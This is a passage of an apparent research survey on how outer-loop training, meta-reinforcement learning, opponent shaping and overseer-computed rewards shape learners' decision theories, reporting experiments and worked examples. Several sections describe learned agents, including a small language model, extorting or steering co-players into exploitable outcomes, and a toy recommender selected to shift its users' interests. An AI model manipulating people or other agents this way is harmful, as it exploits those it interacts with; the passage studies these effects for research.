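PBT produced cooperation even with T = 1, when it compared learners after every step on the reward from that step alone, so a longer horizon cannot explain this result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation between cooperation and reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too and therefore probably gets a higher reward. On any one step, learners with c = 0.9 average a reward of −0.05 and learners with c = 0.1 average −0.45, so a comparison across the population favours the cooperators.

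Cooperating is a sign of a favourable previous action here, just as one-boxing was a sign of a favourable seed in the comparison of runs with different random seeds. A causal evaluation of the current step holds the previous action fixed, and lowering c then always raises the reward. PBT with T = 1 therefore looks evidential about policies.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that don't update themselves. All five start by cooperating and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because its own previous action was cooperation, while the original defector falls to −1/2. If we continue the example under the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT starts to replace defectors with cooperators. Each defector gains for only one step before it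 drops to the bottom of the ranking.

To isolate the effect of the longer horizon, the researchers replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the policy to raise the sum of the last T rewards. This loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. It favours cooperation for an ordinary causal reason, because cooperating at one step raises the reward at the next and the sum includes both rewards. PBT and the outer REINFORCE loop can favour the same behaviour for different reasons, and only the T = 1 case distinguishes them.

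### Q-learners that cooperate without an outer loop

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no meta-optimizer. The agent observed nothing, so its table had two entries, the average rewards that followed cooperating and defecting. Its policy was ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, and in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time.

If each action followed cooperation as often as it followed defection, the average rewards would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But an ε-greedy learner mostly repeats the action it currently favours. Most cooperative acts therefore follow cooperation and earn 0 in periods when it favours cooperation, and most defections follow defection and earn −1/2 in periods when it favours defection. The table averages over both kinds of period, which makes cooperation look better than it is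 at any given moment.

The learner's policy doesn't converge either. During a cooperative period, its occasional exploratory defections earn 1/2, and the entry for defecting rises above the entry for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 and soon switches back. In the 10 mostly cooperative runs, both entries hovered around −0.07. In the others, they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. This lack of convergence is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies, which covers only policies that converge.

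Without a favourable start, the learner always learned to defect. To provide one, the researchers set the initial state to cooperation and gave the learner one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection. The resulting cooperation continued in runs of 50,000 steps, but they have not proved that it lasts forever. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee that a learner will ignore its influence on the future, because the learner's records still contain the correlation, even though its objective excludes later rewards.

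### The recommender experiment and a proposed remedy

The same researchers built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article increases that user type's interest in similar ones, and types that like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks. PBT compared 20 such networks every ten steps and copied the more accurate ones. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds.

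With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. A more accurate recommender might change its users more even without being selected to do so, so the researchers also compared the changes at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it. This comparison is better evidence of selection for influence than the faster drift alone, although the influence is built into the model and the results give little indication of its size in a real news feed.

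The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so none benefits from its own earlier action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a rival in PBT's ranking. A population of cooperators would still earn more than a population of defectors, but defectors rank higher than cooperators within any population.

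In both unit tests, context swapping brought behaviour close to what the learners did without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Context swapping also prevented Q-learners from ending up mostly cooperative. In the recommender experiment, it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users, and without PBT it hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment diverging, so that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. Context swapping needs interchangeable environments, and populations of real users are unlikely to stay interchangeable for long.

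### Scoring well and aiming at the score

An outer loop arguably produces policies that resemble those that scored well. Such policies need not aim at the score, so they may not care about the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the policy clearly doesn't, because it is a single number, with no room for a goal or a model of the next step. Only the selection among such numbers looks far-sighted.

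The objection is weaker for policies that can plan. A planner can respond to a change in its environment before anyone has rewarded the new behaviour, whereas a policy made of fixed habits changes only through further selection. If training conditions vary enough, and the planner's predictions are accurate enough to justify the resources they use, selection may favour it. One could test for planning by changing the environment after training so that the previous action no longer affects the reward. A habitual cooperator would continue to give up 1/2 per step, while an agent that aimed at later reward and understood the change would defect.

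Engineers who tune training runs are also an informal outer loop. Jaderberg and colleagues classify hand tuning as *sequential optimization*, since the results of earlier runs determine the settings of later ones. Hand tuning is usually much weaker than PBT because engineers tend to carry over settings rather than weights, and they compare few runs. Picking the best of 64 runs provides at most six bits of information about what to keep, while PBT with 1,000 learners replaces 200 of them at every interval.

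Even a single choice between runs can matter, however, if the runs already differ in the relevant way. Suppose an engineer launches the 30 Q-learning runs above and keeps the one with the highest average reward. The mostly cooperative runs earn about −0.07 per step and the others a little above −0.5, so the engineer will keep a cooperative one. This choice favors behavior that raises later rewards, although neither the engineer nor the learning algorithm was meant to value them. It is unclear how far ordinary tuning has such effects on large AI systems.

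### Shaping how others learn

A policy's actions can also have a delayed effect by changing what other agents in the environment learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that agents typically improve their own policies without considering how their actions will affect the later learning of others. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet for many rounds, independent learners usually end up defecting against each other.

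*Opponent shaping* is the attempt to account for this effect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, distinguish two approaches. The best-known example of one is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which predicts the co-player's next update and differentiates through it. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two players' parameters and J₁ is the first player's return, LOLA raises

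J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂),

where Δφ₂ is the co-player's predicted update and itself depends on φ₁. An ordinary update treats φ₂ as fixed and so leaves out the effect that runs through Δφ₂. This is another missing term in the gradient, and LOLA supplies it by assuming that it knows how the co-player learns.

The other approach, used in M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) for example, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the score is the sum of returns over many episodes. The co-player keeps learning between episodes, and the effects of its updates show up in later returns, so the meta-optimizer needs no formula for those updates.

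*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) derives a policy gradient for the long game. Real learners usually update after a batch of B parallel games, so one action in one game changes the co-player's update by only about 1/B. But that update affects all B games in the next batch. The method therefore credits an action with the remaining reward from its own game plus the later rewards from all B games. If the gradient left out the other games, it would give far too little weight to the action's effect on the co-player's learning.

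They first studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Each policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

The shaping agent learned to extort a *naive* learner, which ignores its effect on others' learning. It made cooperating profitable enough for the naive learner to cooperate more, and kept the larger share of the gains. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other and kept learning, both became cooperative. Agents in a mixed population of naive and shaping agents also learned to cooperate, even if they always defected at first. A population of only shaping agents kept defecting, because no agent could observe another learning from episode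 to episode.

The two agents' cooperation originates at different levels. A naive learner cooperates with an extorter because cooperative actions now earn more reward, so its own learning algorithm reinforces them. For the shaping agent, ordinary credit within an episode would favour defection against a naive learner, but the optimizer of the long game favours concessions. Both reasons for cooperating are causal, since the co-player sees the moves and learns from them. Opponent shaping therefore extends the range of consequences that training counts without requiring evidential reasoning at any level.

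The same analysis explains why LOLA sometimes fails to produce cooperation. If LOLA looks only a few of the co-player's updates ahead, the imagined co-player still resembles the actual one, which is also trying to extort, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it looks many updates ahead, the imagined co-player has become a naive learner, and the agents try to extort each other and earn little.

Recurrent networks that remember earlier episodes gave similar results when trained on sampled episodes. With the new gradient, shaping agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. With the M-FOS update, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the same networks all defected. The researchers also used a two-player game in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a river, and players can briefly freeze each other. Shaping agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning.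 Among themselves, shaping agents divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than agents trained by the older methods did.

Garcia Segura and colleagues extended the idea to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Two naive copies that trained against each other in 20-round episodes ended up defecting against each other. The researchers then let one agent see a summary of earlier episodes and updated it only once every five episodes, while its co-player updated after each one. This agent learned to steer its co-player into outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In more cooperative games, shaping improved both agents' results.

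Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, train the learning rule itself to shape other agents. After each match, a network with parameters η takes the agent's own experience as input and changes the agent's policy. The meta-optimizer adds noise to these changes and reinforces those that led to higher returns over a lifetime of 100 matches, so it assigns credit to single updates much as a policy gradient does to single actions. At deployment, the rule has no access to its opponents' policies, parameters or rewards. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament across five games.

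The cooperation in this system results partly from the objective its designers chose. In self-play, which made up 40% of the initial training, each agent was scored on the average of both agents' returns, so it gained nothing by taking reward from its copy. Good results in self-play are therefore weak evidence that a purely selfish meta-objective would lead to cooperation. The rule's behaviour against naive learners is better evidence of shaping, because in those lifetimes the agent was scored only on its own return.

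### Co-players that adapt within an episode

These methods separate the levels by having one agent learn quickly and the other slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) drops this separation. Its agents are recurrent networks that read the whole history of an episode, so they can adapt to a co-player while their weights stay fixed.

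Each episode is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. An agent plays against another learning agent in half of its episodes and against a simple player with five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities in the other half. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces. The researchers used two training methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy gradient method. PPI uses a network that predicts actions, observations and rewards, and estimates the value of each action from simulated continuations.

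With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. They ended up defecting against each other when they trained only against other learning agents, and also when they met both kinds of player but knew from the start which kind they were facing. In both variations, the agents had no reason to work out the co-player's strategy during the episode.

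Weis and colleagues reconstructed the path to cooperation in stages. They first trained an agent against simple players only, and it learned to identify each one and move towards the best response within the episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, with an average reward of about 0.9 under PPI and 1.25 under A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. With A2C this stage was unstable, and some pairs later fell back into defection.

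Cooperation here depends on two levels. During an episode, the current policy chooses to cooperate in response to the co-player's moves. Across episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights that produce this response. In the variation with known identities, the same payoffs and training method led to defection, so selection across episodes wasn't enough to produce cooperation without adaptation within them. Ordinary weight updates take the place of a separate meta-optimizer.

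PPI's network also predicts the agent's own actions. The theory behind PPI comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which describes agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. Such agents reason in accordance with EDT, so they can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. PPI similarly estimates an action's value from predictions conditional on that action. It also retrains its network on games from all earlier phases, some more cooperative than others, so opening with cooperation could become evidence that the co-player will do the same.

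The experiment doesn't show that this happened. A2C agents also learned to cooperate without such a model of their own actions, so the co-player's responses over 100 rounds are enough to explain the result. A single round between two copies would be a better test, because neither could respond to what the other had done.

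## Policies that learn within an episode

An outer-loop optimizer can also train a policy that does its own learning. The policy's weights stay fixed while it runs, but it keeps a record of what has happened and changes its behaviour as the record grows. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains policies of this kind, the optimizer learns slowly across many tasks while the policy learns quickly within each one. Even an optimizer that never conditions on what happened in a particular task can produce a policy that conditions on all of it.

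### Scoring a whole lifetime

In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the training program draws a random task, such as a maze with a new layout, at the start of each *lifetime*. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. At every step it receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and the program clears the memory only between tasks. A transformer does not need such a memory if it reads the whole history at every step.

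Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected total reward of a lifetime:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with task M drawn from p(M) and each action drawn from π_θ(a | h).

Here p(M) is the distribution of tasks, T is the number of steps in a lifetime, and h is the history so far. Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards. An ordinary policy gradient method can optimize the policy. After training, the developers freeze the weights and test the policy on new tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game in which some tracks are more slippery than others. Training across tracks teaches the policy how to drive, so on a new track it only has to find out how slippery the surface is.

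The lifetime takes the place of the episode in earlier sections, since its total reward is the return that the optimizer tries to raise.

### A bandit with fixed weights

In a *bandit* task, the policy repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed probability. Suppose there are two arms and a lifetime lasts two pulls. In half the tasks, the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2. In the other half, the probabilities are reversed.

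The expected reward from the first pull is 0.5 on either arm, so a policy can start with the left arm without loss. That arm gives a reward in half of all lifetimes, and in 80% of those it is the better arm. After a reward, pulling it again yields 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and switching yields 0.32. After no reward, switching yields 0.68. The best policy therefore stays after a reward and switches otherwise, for an average return of 1.18 over the two pulls. A policy that ignores the first result averages 1.

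A Bayesian who began with even odds would choose in the same way, because a win on the left arm raises that arm's probability of being the better one to 0.8. The optimizer averaged returns over all lifetimes and searched for the weights with the highest average, without making this update. The agreement result for whole-policy selection explains why the best weights still produce Bayesian behaviour, since the policy has access to its whole history and therefore has perfect recall. In longer lifetimes, the memory needs to hold only a running count. For example, a win on the left followed by a loss on the left brings the odds back to even.

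Scoring whole lifetimes can also train a policy to explore. Suppose the right arm now gives a reward of 0.6 every time, while the left arm still gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in half the tasks and 0.2 in the other half. The first pull of the left arm gives only 0.5 on average. In a lifetime of up to three pulls, the best policy always pulls the right arm, but with four pulls it is better to try the left arm first. Even the simple rule of trying the left arm once and staying with it only after a win gives an average total of 2.42, compared with 2.40 for always pulling the right arm. Training that credited each pull only with its own reward would never produce this behaviour.

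In a policy-dependent environment, Bayesian beliefs no longer determine the best action. Suppose some lifetimes contain counterfactual mugging. A policy with the highest lifetime return could infer from Omega's request that the coin landed tails and use this updated belief in later choices, but it would still behave updatelessly and pay.

### How closely trained networks match the Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument. Because the training program draws tasks from the distribution p(M), the observations that follow any given history occur as often as a Bayesian with p(M) as prior would expect. A network that learns to predict these observations therefore learns Bayesian prediction, even without Bayes' rule being programmed into it. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, the correct probability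 that the next toss is heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The memory states of a small trained network formed a pattern that closely resembled the grid of counts this formula requires.

Duan and colleagues trained policies on reward and compared them with the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for bandits with discounted rewards and an unlimited number of pulls. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average and the Gittins method earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins method, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

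In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim more directly, on ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit. They trained ten networks per task, with lifetimes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones, and on the bandits they earned almost the same rewards as the optimal policy.

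The researchers then asked whether the resemblance extended to the computation. They trained another network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained networks to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse was less reliable. A trained network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different memories, but the Bayesian agent keeps the same counts for both, so its state cannot be translated into both memories. Even untrained networks' states translated fairly well on bandit tasks, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence of shared computation unless the outputs match too.

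For small tasks like these, the evidence for the as-if reading is strong, because the frozen policy behaves like a Bayesian who maximizes expected return. The evidence for the computational reading is more mixed, and two later papers weaken it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) used the same method of comparing states and found that networks trained as in *RL²* matched Bayesian beliefs less closely than networks with added prediction modules. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) estimated uncertainty from the memories of recurrent agents and found the estimates overconfident. An agent can therefore choose well even when its memory summarizes the evidence poorly.

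The theory also requires that the network can represent the Bayesian solution and that training fully converges, according to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. The training objective also determines the policy's attitude to risk. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), training on expected return produces agents that are neutral towards risk and unknown probabilities, but altered training procedures can make them sensitive to both.

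### Three ways to train such a policy

Reward over lifetimes is only one possible training signal. *Algorithm distillation* trains a transformer to predict the next action in records of another reinforcement learner's training. The learner's behaviour improves over each record, so the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict the whole record well. *TR-ICRL* (2026) credits Laskin and colleagues with the underlying hypothesis that a network with fixed weights can carry out a reinforcement learning procedure as it processes its input.

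When Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins method on the hardest bandit, they trained the same architecture to imitate records of that method, and it performed just as well. The network could represent the better policy, but training on reward hadn't produced it.

*Decision-pretrained transformers* learn from a different target. They receive a record of interactions with a task and learn to predict the action that is best in that task. Ortega and colleagues showed in 2019 that predicting an expert's actions in this way leads to *Thompson sampling*, in which the policy chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. In the two-armed bandit, the three training signals lead to different second pulls:

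| Training signal | What the policy approximates | Second pull after a win on the left |
|---|---|---|
| reward over lifetimes | the Bayes-optimal policy | always left |
| another learner's history | that learner | whatever that learner would do |
| the best action in each task | Thompson sampling | left with probability 0.8 |

Thompson sampling earns 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608 on the second pull, less than the 0.68 from always pulling left. The gap can be much larger when there are many arms and few pulls. With 50 arms and 100 pulls in Duan and colleagues' tests, Thompson sampling earned 64.5, while the network trained on reward earned 84.9 and random choice earned 49.8.

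A network that imitates a learner should inherit that learner's decision theory. A Q-learner facing a predictor that reads its policy moves towards two-boxing as it learns, and a network that reproduces the records of that learning will presumably do the same. This could happen even if the network's designers had no view on Newcomb's problem and measured success only by how accurately it predicts the next action.

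### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Imitation can also lead a policy to draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict a prize in whichever box the expert opens.

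Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is still 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*. The expert's action was evidence about the hidden fact θ (here, where the prize is) because θ influenced the action. The model chose without access to θ, so its action carries no such information. The correction is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions and to condition only on what it observes. After action a and observation o, the two rules are:

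- conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- intervening on the action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depends on the hidden fact.

A bandit with five arms shows how large the effect can be. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls an arm and gets no reward. If it conditions on its own pull, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The missing reward multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double even though the pull failed. With the correction, the model updates only on the missing reward, and the odds fall to a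 third of their previous value.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. Two of the three conditioning runs got stuck mainly on a wrong arm, while all three intervening runs were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six runs are only a demonstration, but the calculation explains the difference.

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* to train a network to make the correction. The network predicts the expert's action and then acts on its own prediction. The environment responds to the network's action, and the expert reveals what it would have done instead. Training penalizes the network if it gave the expert's action a low probability. The network's histories contain actions that it chose without knowing θ, so it learns that its own actions carry no information about θ. This method requires an expert who can respond during training. Ortega and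 colleagues consider learning the correction from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem, because the records don't show what would have followed a different action.

Training on reward avoids the problem because the policy's own actions fill its histories from the start. Algorithm distillation should also avoid it if the histories include everything the source learner based its actions on. If the source learner remembered more than the transformer can read, its actions again carry hidden information.

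### When half the tasks contain a predictor

An invented illustration shows how this correction relates to the choice between evidential and causal decision theory. Each lifetime consists of repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, with 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. In half the lifetimes, a predictor foresees the action that the policy will draw, with 90% accuracy, and fills the box accordingly. In the other half, a fair coin determines whether the box is full. The policy isn't told which kind of lifetime it is in, but after each round it learns whether the box was full. If c is its credence that there is a predictor, its expected rewards are:

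| Action | With the predictor | With the coin | With credence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 9 | 5 | 5 + 4c |
| both boxes | 6 | 10 | 10 − 4c |

One-boxing is better when c is above 5/8. The policy begins with c = 1/2, so it should take both boxes, for an expected reward of 8 rather than 7. A round is a *match* if the box was full after one-boxing or empty after two-boxing. Whichever action the policy takes, a match has a probability of 0.9 with the predictor and 0.5 with the coin. Both actions are therefore equally informative, so the policy has no reason to explore and can choose the action with the higher expected reward.

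If the opaque box is empty in the first round, c rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, and the policy should take one box next. If the box is full, c falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17, and the policy should take both again. Over a long lifetime, the policy averages about 9 per round with the predictor and 10 with the coin, or 9.5 overall. A policy that always takes both boxes averages 8.

A causal reasoner could hold the same beliefs about whether there is a predictor, but it would take both boxes in every round. Training on lifetime return therefore favours a policy that uses the expected reward given both its history and its present action, which in this environment behaves like an evidential decision theorist. It does so only after it has evidence of a predictor, so a tester who watched only coin lifetimes would see it two-box except for brief periods of one-boxing after chance matches.

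Suppose the network learned by imitating an expert who knew which kind of lifetime it was and chose the more profitable action 90% of the time. In its first round, the network takes one box and finds it empty. Under the corrected rule, its credence that there is a predictor is then 0.17. If it also conditions on its own action, the odds of a predictor are 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.5, which gives a credence of 0.64. Imitating the expert, it then one-boxes again with probability 0.61, compared with 0.23 under the corrected rule.

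The expert's knowledge linked the action to the kind of lifetime. This link disappears when the network chooses for itself, and the correction removes it by dropping P(a | θ). The action is still linked to the contents of the box because the predictor foresees the action, and the correction keeps this link as part of P(o | θ, a). A policy can therefore be causal in what it infers from its past actions and still evidential in how it chooses its next one.

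### When one kind of task dominates

How quickly the policy should respond to evidence depends on the mix of tasks in training. If only 2% of lifetimes contain the predictor, a Bayesian needs eight matches in a row before one-boxing becomes the better choice. If lifetimes last eight rounds or fewer, the best policy always takes both boxes, so it behaves exactly as a causal reasoner would.

Training can also weaken a policy's dependence on evidence that would still be useful. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, trained recurrent policies on a task with two hidden modes. A signal reveals the mode, some distractions follow, and the policy must then choose an action from memory. Galozy first trained the policies with both modes equally common, and they learned to use the signal. Galozy then continued training with one mode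 in 98% of tasks.

The return in the common mode stayed stable while the final choice depended less and less on the signal. This dependence declined before performance dropped on a reversed mix of tasks. Galozy proves that training will weaken the dependence, at least locally, if the rare mode is rare enough and the gradient from the common mode points sufficiently toward weakening it. The theorem doesn't establish how often real training meets these conditions. But it gives a reason not to infer from a high return that a policy still learns within its lifetime, because a policy that always assumed the common mode would be wrong in only 2% of tasks.

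### In-context learning in language models

Language models adapt to examples in a prompt without changing their weights. When the examples are the model's own earlier attempts with their scores, researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, citing Song and colleagues, that a model can maximize a numerical reward this way. But improvement from one attempt to the next doesn't show that the model used the scores.

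Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this by changing the scores given to a model's attempts but not the attempts themselves. On two programming benchmarks and a text-based science game, a 9-billion-parameter model improved over repeated attempts. It improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts seemed the best, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them.

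A further test with six models kept the attempts in the prompt the same and changed only their scores. Of 360 combinations of model and programming task, only 14 improved more with true scores than with both random and reversed ones. This criterion is strict because it counts a tie as evidence that the scores made no difference, and 213 combinations showed no improvement at all.

The most informative measurements are of how often the model repeated earlier attempts. When the prompt contained no earlier attempts, 16% of the model's programs matched one of ten stored attempts. When the prompt included those attempts without scores, 34% did. In that condition, the model reproduced the lowest-scoring attempt in 3.1% of its answers and the highest-scoring one in 1.8%. Adding the true scores changed these figures to 2.5% and 3.0%. The scores therefore shifted the model toward the better attempt,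 but this effect was small compared with the effect of seeing the attempts.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mainly imitate what is in the prompt. The pattern also resembles self-delusion, in which a model treats its own past output as if it came from someone who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues predicted such errors for language models in 2021. A model's words are its actions and the user's words are its observations, but ordinary training on text doesn't distinguish between them.

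Training language models across several attempts at a task can make them adapt better. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after each failure. They credited every action with the later rewards from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the return of the next attempt and 0.36 times that of the one after. A failed attempt could therefore earn credit if it helped a later one succeed. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

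Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, gave each lifetime a single score, the number of successful attempts out of three. They trained on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on two games that the models had never met in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on the third attempt were:

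| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the base model | 22% | 27% |
| reward for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| reward over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Training on single attempts helped in the maze but made the model slightly worse at Mastermind. The model trained over three attempts improved from one attempt to the next in both games, and after a failure it explored more new places in the maze than the other two models. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents and reports that its models adapt to opponents they did not meet in training.

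These gains are good evidence that lifetime training produces policies that learn from their history in unfamiliar tasks. They are weaker evidence of learning from reward, because a model that remembers a dead end can avoid it without receiving a score. Kwon and colleagues' test could be applied to the trained models, with the scores reversed and the observations unchanged, to measure how much of the improvement depends on the rewards.

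## When an overseer computes the reward

In most of the examples so far, the environment supplied the reward, such as the money in a box. In much of today's training, a person or another model computes the reward after looking at what the agent did, and that computation can also follow a decision theory. Suppose an overseer has to score an agent for taking only the opaque box, without seeing what was in it. The overseer has to estimate what one-boxing is worth, and CDT and EDT give different estimates.

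The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano argues that this design avoids "lock-in", where a goal-directed AI may be unable to fix a bad choice of decision theory. When an unforeseen case comes up, Arthur will instead do whatever Hugh most approves of. The decision theory would then be Hugh's, and Oesterheld's 2019 paper works out when this is true.

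### The model

The agent makes a single decision, and the model has five variables:

- A, the agent's action
- H, the history of the world, including what influenced the agent and what the action influences
- O, whatever the overseer observes of H
- E, extra information about how to calculate the reward, which only the overseer has
- R, the reward

The overseer sees the action, knows everything the agent knows, and cares about a utility U that depends only on H. In Newcomb's problem, H includes the contents of the opaque box, which are correlated with the action but not affected by it.

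With lower-case letters for the values of these variables, the overseer can calculate the reward in two ways:

- evidential overseer: r = E[U | e, a, o]
- causal overseer: r = E[U | e, do(a), o]

The agent also has a choice of theory. It can maximize E[R | a], as EDT recommends, or E[R | do(a)], as CDT recommends.

A causal overseer agrees that once the agent has acted, the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of the utility achieved, since an agent that took both boxes probably got only $1,000. She objects only to choosing actions by that formula. But the agent will choose by whatever rewards she gives it, so she must either give rewards she considers inaccurate or teach the agent to choose in a way she considers wrong. Oesterheld suggests that she might prefer the inaccurate rewards, because her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly.

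### Whose theory determines the choice

Which decision theory describes the whole system's behaviour depends on what the overseer bases the reward on. The extremes are that she observes so much of the outcome that she can learn nothing more about U from the action, and that she knows only what she can infer about the outcome from the action. The table gives the theory for each case, along with its choice in Newcomb's problem.

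| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the outcome | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | CDT, both boxes | CDT, both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | CDT, both boxes | EDT, one box |
| EDT | CDT | EDT, one box | CDT, both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | EDT, one box | EDT, one box |

The agent's decision theory determines the choice if the overseer sees the outcome before computing the reward, but the overseer's own decision theory determines it if she sees only the action. For example, if the agent uses causal decision theory and the overseer uses evidential decision theory, the choice follows causal decision theory in the first case and evidential decision theory in the second.

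Suppose first that the overseer sees the outcome. The agent averages the reward over everything she might observe if it set its action to a:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(e, o | do(a)) × E[U | e, a, o]

Given o, the action carries no further information about U, so both of the overseer's formulas give the same number. We can therefore replace a with do(a) in the last factor:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(e, o | do(a)) × E[U | e, do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

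The last step uses the law of total expectation. Averaging an estimate over all the evidence that might come in gives the same value as the estimate without that evidence. The agent therefore ranks actions by causal expected utility, even though the overseer used the evidential formula.

Now suppose that the overseer sees only the action, so that the reward is E[U | e, a]. The extra information e is independent of the action, so the action and the reward are connected only because the action causes the reward. Setting the action and observing it then lead to the same prediction about the reward:

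E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) × E[U | e, a] = E[U | a]

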